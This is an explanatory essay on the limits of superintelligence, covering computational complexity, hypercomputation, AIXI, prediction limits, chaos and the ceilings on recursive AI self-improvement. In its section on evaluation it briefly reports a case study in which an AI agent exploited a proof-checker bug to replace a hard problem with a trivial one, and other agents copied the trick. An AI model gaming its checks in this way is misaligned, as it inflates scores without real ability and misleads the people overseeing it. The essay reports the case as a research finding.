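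A quantum computer would therefore need about 2.7 × 10³⁸ checks for a 256-bit key. At a billion checks per second, this would take 8.5 × 10²¹ years. Dividing the keys among a million quantum computers would make the search only a thousand times faster. Doubling the length of the key cancels the quantum advantage.

### When hard problems turn out to be manageable

The square-root limit applies to problems without any structure to exploit, but most useful problems have some. RSA encryption, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Trying every 512-bit number would take longer than the table above allows for the whole Earth, but in 1999 a team broke a 512-bit RSA key with a few hundred ordinary computers, because factoring has mathematical shortcuts. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm uses a repeating pattern in the arithmetic to factor large numbers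 in far fewer steps.

Theorems about hard problems also usually concern the worst cases. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, out of more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. Engineers checking chip designs can routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of switches because real designs have regularities that the worst cases lack.

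An approximate answer is often good enough too. If every rule in a 3-SAT puzzle mentions three different switches, a random setting breaks a given rule only when all three switches are wrong, which has a probability of 1/8. Random guessing therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. But Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths, even for puzzles in which some setting satisfies every rule.

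Computational hardness is therefore a weak reason to doubt that a machine could design drugs or run a company far better than people do, since neither task requires perfect answers to the worst cases. It is a much better reason to think a superintelligence might fail to break a well-designed cipher, because cryptographers try to make every case hard and an approximately correct key is useless.

### Machines that would go beyond Turing's

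A hypercomputer is a device that could compute something no Turing machine can, such as the answer to every halting question. Theorists have proposed several, and each relies on something infinite.

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network could solve problems that a Turing machine cannot if its connection strengths had infinite precision. The infinitely many digits of a single strength could hold the answer to every halting question, with a 1 for each program that stops and a 0 for each that doesn't. But each extra binary digit requires halving the noise. Even if someone could place a mark on a metre-long rod to within the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which physicists doubt that distance has a clear meaning), the mark's position would record only about 116 bits. The Bekenstein bound also limits the information that any object of finite size and energy can hold.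 The builder would also need to know the answers already to set the number correctly.

Another proposal is a machine that doubles its speed after every step, like the mind in Tipler's collapsing universe. In a fixed space, the energy this requires would soon form a black hole.

In general relativity's equations for an ideal rotating black hole, someone who falls in reaches an inner horizon after a finite time on their own watch. By then, signals from the whole infinite future of the outside universe could have reached them. Before falling in, they could leave a computer outside to run a program and send a signal if the program ever stopped. If they reached the inner horizon without receiving a signal, they would know that the program runs for ever.

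This scheme faces several obstacles. The computer would have to run for an unlimited time without breaking down or running out of memory and energy. The black hole would also have to last for ever, but Hawking's theory predicts that it evaporates. Light that falls in late gains energy without limit as it approaches the inner horizon, so it would probably destroy both the observer and the horizon. Even an observer who survived could not bring the answer back out of the black hole.

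A working hypercomputer would also be hard to recognise. If its output was that a program stops, anyone could in principle check by running the program, but running a program for any finite time could not confirm that it never stops. And an ordinary computer could store any finite list of correct answers, so no finite test could prove that a device had gone beyond Turing's limits.

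## The ideal agent AIXI and the limits of prediction

A machine that could run any number of programs for any length of time in an instant would still have to find out what kind of world it was in. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal way to predict, and in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an ideal way to act. Nobody can build Hutter's agent, AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of the most intelligent agent possible, one whose limits do not come from slow hardware.

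### Solomonoff's predictor

The predictor receives a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It uses every program that could have produced the digits so far, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then adds up the weights of the programs that output 0 next, and does the same for those that output 1.

Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only two programs produce them. One repeats "01" for ever and is 10 bits long. The other writes 010101 and then only 1s, and is 16 bits long. The first has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives a 64/65 (98.5 per cent) probability that the next digit is 0. If a 1 appears instead, it discards the first program.

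The predictor can make only a limited number of mistakes. It always guesses the more likely digit, so each time it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start (provided no program is the beginning of another), so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) remains. But if a program of K bits produces the sequence, the predictor never discards that program, whose weight is 2^(−K), so m can't be greater than K. The length of the shortest program that produces a sequence is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this same limit on wrong predictions. A sequence with a complexity of 1,000 bits can cause at most 1,000 mistakes, even if it goes on forever. It may still cause hundreds, because even unlimited computation doesn't supply the evidence needed to tell one program from another.

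### From predicting to acting

AIXI also has to choose what to do. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A "world" is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for each series of actions. The value of a strategy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum covers every computable world ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν, and V(π, ν) is the average total reward the strategy π would earn in ν, scaled to between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, so the total stays finite. AIXI is the strategy with the highest Υ.

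In a toy example, an agent has a red button, a green button and ten presses that count equally. There are only two possible worlds. In the first, which takes 3 bits to describe, red gives a reward of 0.6 and green gives nothing. In the second, which takes 5 bits, red gives 0.6 and green gives 1. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent considers the first world four times as likely.

| Strategy | Total in the first world | Total in the second world | Weighted average |
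|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Always green | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Green once, then whichever pays more | 5.4 | 10 | 6.32 |

The agent tries green first, although it will probably get nothing for that press. With fewer than six presses it would never try green, because it would have too little time to use what it learned. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it does so whenever it expects that to increase its total reward.

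In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed Υ as a measure of intelligence, which they defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that this score is below 1, because in one of the computable worlds every action earns nothing. Intelligence in this sense has a maximum, but the scale doesn't show how far below it people are.

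Having the highest average score also doesn't mean that AIXI scores highest in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads. A driving system designed for Earth would do better here but worse in environments unrelated to driving. The comparison is a little unfair, since AIXI could first study the same data as the car's designers.

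### Why AIXI cannot be built

AIXI is not computable. To weigh the programs, it would have to determine which of them will ever produce another observation, and that would require solving the halting problem. A real computer can approximate AIXI by running more programs for longer, but Genewein and colleagues note that simple versions of this approach need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily.

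A computable strategy can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Leike and Hutter's proof uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first k steps. Later rewards count for so little that mistakes after step k hardly matter. But someone would have to work out the entries, and the table would be enormous. If each step could bring any of 1,000 observations, there would be 10¹²⁰ possible histories after 40 steps, which is about the number of operations Lloyd estimated the universe has performed so far.

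AIXI also isn't part of the world it models. It considers only computable worlds, and since it isn't computable itself, none of them can contain it. It therefore can't represent that its thinking happens in a machine that someone could damage or switch off, or model a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their world and can reason about others like themselves.

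### When the description language matters

The length of a description depends on the programming language, but this matters little for prediction. A fixed program of c bits can translate one language into another, so changing the language adds at most c to the limit on mistakes. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter constructed a language that makes AIXI follow almost any computable strategy they choose, such as doing nothing. In this language, a very short description specifies a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen strategy but permanently stops giving reward after the first departure. They call this going to hell. While AIXI follows the strategy, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it never gets evidence against the world with the hell.

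Suppose the threatening world has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of worlds a weight of 1/200. AIXI then assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to the threat being real, and expects at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward if it disobeys. It will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Yet the change of language seems small, since it adds less than eight bits to the description of every other world.

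In one example, AIXI has to predict digits and follows a strategy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The predictor avoids this problem because it sees the correct digit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

The same trick undermines the measure of intelligence. An AIXI that uses one language can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and there is some language for which doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

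These languages are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" language that would exclude them. In 2010 Markus Müller tried ranking universal machines by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the ranking never settles. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. In 2013 Tor Lattimore designed an agent that eventually does well on average whatever its language, but it has to take actions that by its own estimate are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent in the real world might not survive them. Even with unlimited computing, an agent seems to depend on reasonable starting beliefs, which it can't get through more computation.

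### A powerful predictor cannot be simple

Solomonoff's predictor isn't computable, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program does nearly as well, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For any computable predictor p, a second program can run p and, at each step, output the binary digit that p did not predict. This produces a sequence on which p is always wrong. The second program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, because p fails to learn it. The complexity of p must therefore be at least about n bits.

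Random guesses don't help, because the second program can always write whichever digit p is less likely to choose, so p is right at most half the time on average.

Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact. Some predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits has a complexity of about 1,021 bits, plus a constant. It runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and follows one that matches the data. To determine when to stop waiting for the others, it needs a built-in count of the programs that go on producing digits for ever. No general procedure can compute that count for every program length.

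The theorem rules out a short program that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, however much data it gets. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s. An intelligence could keep raising the level of complexity it can handle by becoming more complex itself, but there would always be sequences it couldn't learn.

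How much this matters depends on what produces the sequence. A rival with a copy of an AI's code could work out what the AI will predict and do the opposite, if it could run the code fast enough. An astronomer predicting the motion of the planets doesn't have this problem, because the planets don't respond to the predictions.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose three boxes each contain a prize or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, opening one box reveals nothing about the others. In whatever order someone opens them, each new box has a 50 per cent chance of containing a prize.

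A similar theorem covers learning from examples. If every possible pattern is equally likely, past cases give no information about new ones, and a sophisticated learner does no better on average than a crude one. Because the theorem depends on that assumption, it doesn't by itself show that general intelligence is impossible.

However, the theorem requires an unusual set of problems. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the standard version holds for a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that moving the contents of the boxes around always gives an arrangement that is also in the set. Ten boxes have 1,024 possible arrangements, which can form 2¹⁰²⁴ different sets, but only 2,048 of those sets meet the condition. Igel and Toussaint think practical classes of problems are unlikely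 to meet it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem also fails for functions whose inputs can be any real number, apart from a few extreme cases.

Real problems have patterns, but data drawn uniformly at random from all possible data would almost always contain nothing to learn. For example, fewer than one in a million random 1,000-bit strings can be compressed by more than 20 bits. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are far simpler than this and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. In their experiments, language models favoured simple sequences even before training, and networks designed for images could compress data unrelated to vision.

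This is a convincing reply to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that machines can't be generally intelligent. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others across every logically possible problem, but a real learner faces only the problems of one world. The theorem does show that every learner relies on some assumption about which patterns are likely. Solomonoff's weights are one such assumption, and its success so far can't prove that it will keep working.

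### Predicting the universe from inside it

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature. If it could also analyse all this, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". AIXI observes its world from outside, but any real predictor would be part of the universe it was predicting. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that being part of the universe is enough to make complete prediction impossible.

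Wolpert's theory starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. In each history, an inference device has a setup and a conclusion. The setup includes everything about how someone has prepared the device, such as the question it is to answer. The conclusion is a single yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup ensures that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history with that setup. This definition covers observing, remembering and controlling as well as predicting.

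The simplest thing that a device can't infer is its own conclusion. If it is asked whether it will answer "no", both possible answers are wrong. Wolpert also gives a version about the future. Suppose the universe is deterministic and reversible, and let N be the set of states it could be in at noon if the device shows "yes" at eleven o'clock. At ten, someone asks the device whether the universe will be outside N at noon, and it has to answer at eleven. Both answers are wrong, because the universe will be in N if the device shows "yes" and outside N if it shows "no".

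This argument applies even to a hypercomputer, and it doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. Even a device whose program already contained the correct answer would fail, because displaying that answer would make it false. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, a restatement from 2017, Wolpert considers adding a second device for the questions the first can't answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them. But the three together form a larger device, and there is also a question that it can't answer correctly.

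Two devices also can't both be able to predict each other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob says yes and is right, Alice also says yes, which is wrong because Bob didn't say no. If Bob says no and is right, Alice also says no, which is wrong because Bob did say no. At least one of them must be wrong, however intelligent they are.

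This proof requires that the setup of one device never restricts the setup of the other. Among devices that are independent in this sense, at most one can infer all the others. Wolpert proves a related result without assuming independence. One device can emulate another if it can choose the other's setup and infer the conclusion that follows. No two devices can emulate each other, so a universe can contain at most one that emulates all the rest. Wolpert jokingly calls this a "monotheism theorem". Such a device would have to be infinite, and could have this power at only one moment.

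### What Wolpert's definitions assume

Wolpert requires perfect reliability, so a device that answered correctly in all but one of a trillion histories would still fail to infer the quantity. He also derived limits for devices that may make errors, including one on the product of two devices' error probabilities, but the simple impossibility proofs don't show how accurate an ordinary forecaster can be.

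The definition is otherwise lenient. A device gets credit for a correct answer even if it was accidental, and it needn't understand anything. The impossibility results are stronger as a result, since devices fail even by this standard. A single device that could infer everything would also be less impressive than it sounds, and the theorem doesn't show that one exists.

The device must also be able to answer the question in its negative form, which makes the contradiction possible. Wolpert defends this requirement by arguing that someone who knows a fact can answer any simple question about it. That seems reasonable, but it means the impossible questions may be ones nobody cares about. For any particular quantity, the theory allows some device that infers it. An astronomer can predict an eclipse because the Moon's path doesn't depend on the prediction.

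The limit is more relevant when a prediction affects the outcome. An AI that tried to foresee all its own future decisions would have to make those decisions first, or leave some of them out. But a forecaster can often allow for the effect of a forecast. A government that expects a warning to reduce traffic by a tenth can include that reduction in the warning. This is harder when someone responds by making the forecast false, as a competitor might. A superintelligence would probably find people easier to predict than other superintelligences.

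### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If an initial error d doubles every T seconds, it becomes d × 2^(t/T) after t seconds. To forecast one doubling time further ahead, an observer needs to halve the initial error, which means measuring one more binary digit. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend it by only about 20 days, and another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

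More computing power can't extend a forecast beyond what the precision of the measurements allows. Even an error as small as the Planck length would grow to a metre in less than two minutes if it doubled every second. No instrument comes near that precision, and quantum uncertainty becomes a limit at much larger scales. Weather may be even harder to predict, because disturbances in small eddies tend to grow faster than those in large storms. Each additional digit of precision may then extend the forecast by less than the one before.

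Chaos limits detailed forecasts more than general ones. Li points out that physicists can predict how a gas expands without tracking its molecules. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day 30 years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence could also give accurate probabilities when it couldn't be certain, or steer a system by making small corrections, as pilots do when they land a plane without predicting every gust.

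### Missing data

Some questions cannot be answered from the available data. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and loses the records of 200. Of the other 800, half recovered. The recovery rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the 200 recovered, to 60 per cent, if they all did. Reasoning about the 800 records cannot narrow this range without an assumption about the rest. Comparing two treatments is harder because nobody observes how a patient would have done on the treatment they did not receive.

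*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about such gaps, welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The hospital example shows why one might reject it. The simplest assumption is that the missing patients resembled the others, which gives a recovery rate of 50 per cent. But the true rate is lower if patients who got worse were more likely to go elsewhere, and the simplicity of the first assumption is no evidence that they weren't.

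A superintelligence might find other evidence that people had overlooked, such as pharmacy receipts. It could also run a better trial. But a trial to find out whether patients survive for five years would take five years, unless the AI could find a reliable early sign of survival or simulate patients accurately enough to replace real ones.

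## Self-improving AI and the ceilings on its growth

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress start from I. J. Good's idea that machines could design better machines. In some, AI's abilities become infinite on a particular date. This infinite result comes from an assumption about growth, and any ceiling on AI's abilities rules it out. But if the ceiling is high enough, progress toward it could still look like an explosion.

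### Where the infinity comes from

Let x be the level of AI and dx/dt the speed at which it improves. If dx/dt = kx, the level grows by the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. Now suppose that the percentage itself rises with the level:

dx/dt = kx^(1+a), where a is greater than zero

Starting from a level x₀, the solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − a k x₀^a t)^(1/a)

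The level becomes infinite at t = 1/(a k x₀^a), when the bracket reaches zero. This is called hyperbolic growth, and Ray Solomonoff applied it to self-improving AI in 1985. If a = 1, x₀ = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, the level doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and becomes infinite after two years.

Multiplying the speed by (1 − x/M) adds a ceiling M, because this factor falls to zero as the level x approaches M. The last column below uses a ceiling of 1,000.

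| Years | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 2.5 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 1.98 | 2.7 | 100 | 70 |
| 2 | 2.7 | infinite | 184 |
| 2.02 | 2.7 | undefined | 984 |

With the ceiling, the curve is a very steep S. The level climbs from 70 to 984 in about two weeks and then flattens out. At 1.8 years, the level is only 2 per cent lower than it would be without the ceiling, so someone measuring progress then could hardly tell that a ceiling existed, let alone where it was.

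If a is zero, growth is exponential, and if a is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction, calling acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

### Arguments that growth will run out

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Walsh gave six arguments against runaway growth. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that they would then improve explosively. One of his arguments is diminishing returns. If the first improvement raises a system's intelligence by half and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original level.

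Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking improvements can also add up to infinity, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. But this sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so it is a poor model for an intelligence explosion. The two series show that growth depends on how fast the returns diminish, which can only be determined by measurement.

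Walsh also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's own ability to learn. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. Yampolskiy called this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but answered that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. The objection is somewhat weaker now because AI systems do part of the work of improving AI.

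Walsh and Yampolskiy hardly disagree about physical limits. Walsh saw little reason to assume that these limits are far above human intelligence, and Yampolskiy thought they might be too far away to matter. Yampolskiy is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers would avoid the limits of computational complexity, since they provide only a quadratic speedup for unstructured search.

Kevin Kelly asked in *Wired* in 2017, of the limit of intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He also argued that every mind involves trade-offs, so one that did everything would do nothing especially well. A blog post, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, concedes that no intelligence can be infinite or perfectly general. But it argues that many limits on human brains come from biology, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons need.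 It also notes that people's mental abilities tend to rise together, the opposite of what we'd expect from Kelly's trade-offs. This is a good answer to Kelly's question, because it's very unlikely that these biological limits happen to allow the highest possible intelligence. But the post doesn't show how much higher the limit is.

François Chollet, the creator of the AI programming tool Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and tools, so improving a brain alone achieves little. He wrote that science already improves itself, yet its progress is roughly linear because some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck.

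In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky named a fallacy, "bounded, therefore harmless", and illustrated it with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill anyone nearby. He also disputed the idea that a single mind must depend on a slow-moving culture, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. The fallacy is real, and anyone who argues that physical limits make AI safe commits it. The Go example is weaker support for his case, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and always knows who won, while most research needs experiments and lacks such a clear result.

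Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, AI might progress 50 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, his guess implies that just under 2 per cent of research time goes on things that faster thinking cannot shorten. If researchers spent half their time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thought would only double the pace. Chollet's bottlenecks therefore matter a great deal, but their size is an empirical question that neither essay answers.

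In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the growth assumption. He argued that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim that lacks strong enough evidence, and that good ideas usually get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

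Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers could be copied. If the effective supply of computing grew tenfold a year, it would take about 15 months to be able to run 18 times as many AI researchers, whereas training that many people took decades. They somewhat underrate the problem, because research gets harder with each advance rather than with each year, so a field that moved ten times as fast would also use up its easy ideas ten times as fast. As they acknowledge, their reply also covers only the thinking in research, not the experiments.

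### How much room is left

Forecasters can measure the ceiling on AI growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Cutting the operations a task needs to a tenth therefore raises effective compute as much as using ten times as many chips. In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought estimated how much effective compute could still grow, in what they presented as a rough note.

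| Source of growth | Room in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | comparison with how people learn |
| Chips | 6 | the Landauer limit |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times as much energy from solar power |
| The rest of the Sun's output | 9 | a billion times as much energy again |

Together these make 33 orders of magnitude. The chip figure depends on replacing ordinary chips, which have only about two orders of magnitude left.

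The software figure is the weakest. It starts from an estimate that a brain performs 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up, or 10¹⁵ per second for about 30 years. Davidson and colleagues expected GPT-6 to need 10²⁹ operations for training. If the trained model got as much out of each operation as a brain does, people would be 10⁵ times as efficient at learning, which accounts for the first five orders of magnitude in the software figure.

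The other eight orders of magnitude are the midpoint of a range from 4 to 12, taken from an estimate that Davidson had not yet published. The reasons behind the estimate are sensible: people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and evolution had to work within the constraints of biology. But the numbers are hard to believe when converted into time. Eight orders of magnitude below 30 years is about ten seconds, so ideal software would have to learn everything a person learns between birth and the age of 30 with ten seconds' worth of a brain's operations. Across the range, the requirement runs from about a day's worth down to a millisecond's worth, in which a neuron can take a single step.

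A day's worth seems at least conceivable, since brains spend much of their effort on seeing and moving. The starting figures are uncertain. The first five orders of magnitude become seven if a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, or three if it performs 10¹⁷. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is little data on how much computing developers have used to train models since 2024.

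Some parts of the software also have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run on AI chips. If these already run at half of the maximum possible efficiency, their efficiency can at most double.

A total of nine orders of magnitude, which assumes the low end of the software range, is therefore easier to defend than 13. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Nine such increases would still add about 135 points, eight times the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, if the relationship held that far.

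### When the ceilings would bind

Genewein and colleagues, in a Google DeepMind report first published in June 2026 and later revised, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and software becomes three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

The table uses this estimate in two ways, both starting in February 2025. The middle column assumes effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and uses up the four sources in turn. The last column uses each source's own recent rate and assumes that AI's energy use grows as fast as spending.

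| Ceiling | Tenfold a year, one source after another | Each source at its own rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2038 | 2052 |
| Chips | 2044 | 2059 |
| Energy on Earth | 2049 | 2037 |
| All of the Sun's output | 2058 | 2060 |

At the separate rates, energy on Earth would run out 15 years before the room for better software did. But these dates work better as a warning about extrapolation than as forecasts, because collecting the Sun's whole output by 2060 would mean building a Dyson sphere in 35 years.

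Money would run out much sooner. If annual spending on AI hardware began at $100 billion and grew 2.5-fold each year, it would equal today's world economic output within eight years. AI could make the economy grow faster, but factories, power stations and mines take years to build. Dettmers's forecast that scaling would end by 2027 relies on such costs, not on physics.

The dates also depend heavily on whether progress speeds up or slows down. If the first order of magnitude takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all 33 would take 9.7 years. If each instead takes 10 per cent longer, they would take 222 years. Early in the process, a forecaster could easily mistake one case for the other.

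### What could slow progress first

Genewein and colleagues list several frictions that could slow AI long before it reaches any physical limit. Developers may run out of good training data, and by one estimate high-quality text will run out before 2030. Money, energy or chips may not grow fast enough, today's neural networks may prove inadequate, and research may get harder. Governments may also slow AI deliberately, especially after accidents. Genewein and colleagues suggest something that could offset each friction. For example, AI systems can generate their own data, and revenue from better AI can pay for more chips. They consider the net effect an open question.

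A less familiar friction, the abstraction barrier, is that AI models learn mainly from concepts people have already formed and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could develop general relativity. Researchers could test a milder version of this claim by training a model on old texts and seeing which later discoveries it made, although there may be too few texts to train a capable model. If new concepts have to come from experiments, progress would depend on how fast chemicals react and organisms grow.

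Evaluation may be a more urgent problem. A self-improving system needs a way to tell whether a change has made it better, and people cannot easily grade work that is beyond them. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, Paglieri and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others protested and organised a boycott. An AI that used such a flawed test to guide its improvement would get higher scores without becoming better at mathematics.

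Genewein and colleagues also write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They use the term for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Such a system would still have to wait for experiments it could not simulate, build things from available materials and act on incomplete measurements. But they admit that these limits seldom settle practical questions. Nobody can deduce from the speed of light or the halting problem whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Chess programs, for example, can beat every human player even though no foreseeable computer could play perfectly.

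### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself in 2026. In their model, progress accelerates without outside help if

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of software progress > 1

The last factor is 6.5, because the Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. They use 1 for the return to research, because software efficiency and the effort spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. The middle factor must then be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent.

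Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so a 10 per cent boost to research effort would eventually lead to another 6 per cent, then 3.5 per cent and so on, adding up to about 24 per cent. This is like Walsh's series of shrinking improvements, with a ratio of 0.6 instead of a half. Feedback at this level speeds up progress, but cannot keep it accelerating unless developers keep adding people and chips.

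The conclusion would reverse under another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that software becomes ten times as efficient each year. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain of 9 per cent. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. More effort for the same progress would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

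Estimates of how much AI has raised productivity vary widely. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, staff estimated that AI had made them roughly four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people judge their own productivity badly. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial is still a reason to discount self-reports.

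Results from tests of AI research skills are also mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging. Progress could therefore come in spurts, as AI speeds up the parts of research that are easy to check until the remaining parts limit the overall pace. AI might also become much better at improving its own code without becoming much better at other work, in which case the effect on the wider economy would be small.

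The overall pace of AI progress may not show when self-sustaining growth begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another mathematical model, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further research gets harder. In this model, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Improvements that spread between companies could also make the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single company is. But if research keeps getting harder, the self-amplification can end, possibly long before AI reaches any physical ceiling.
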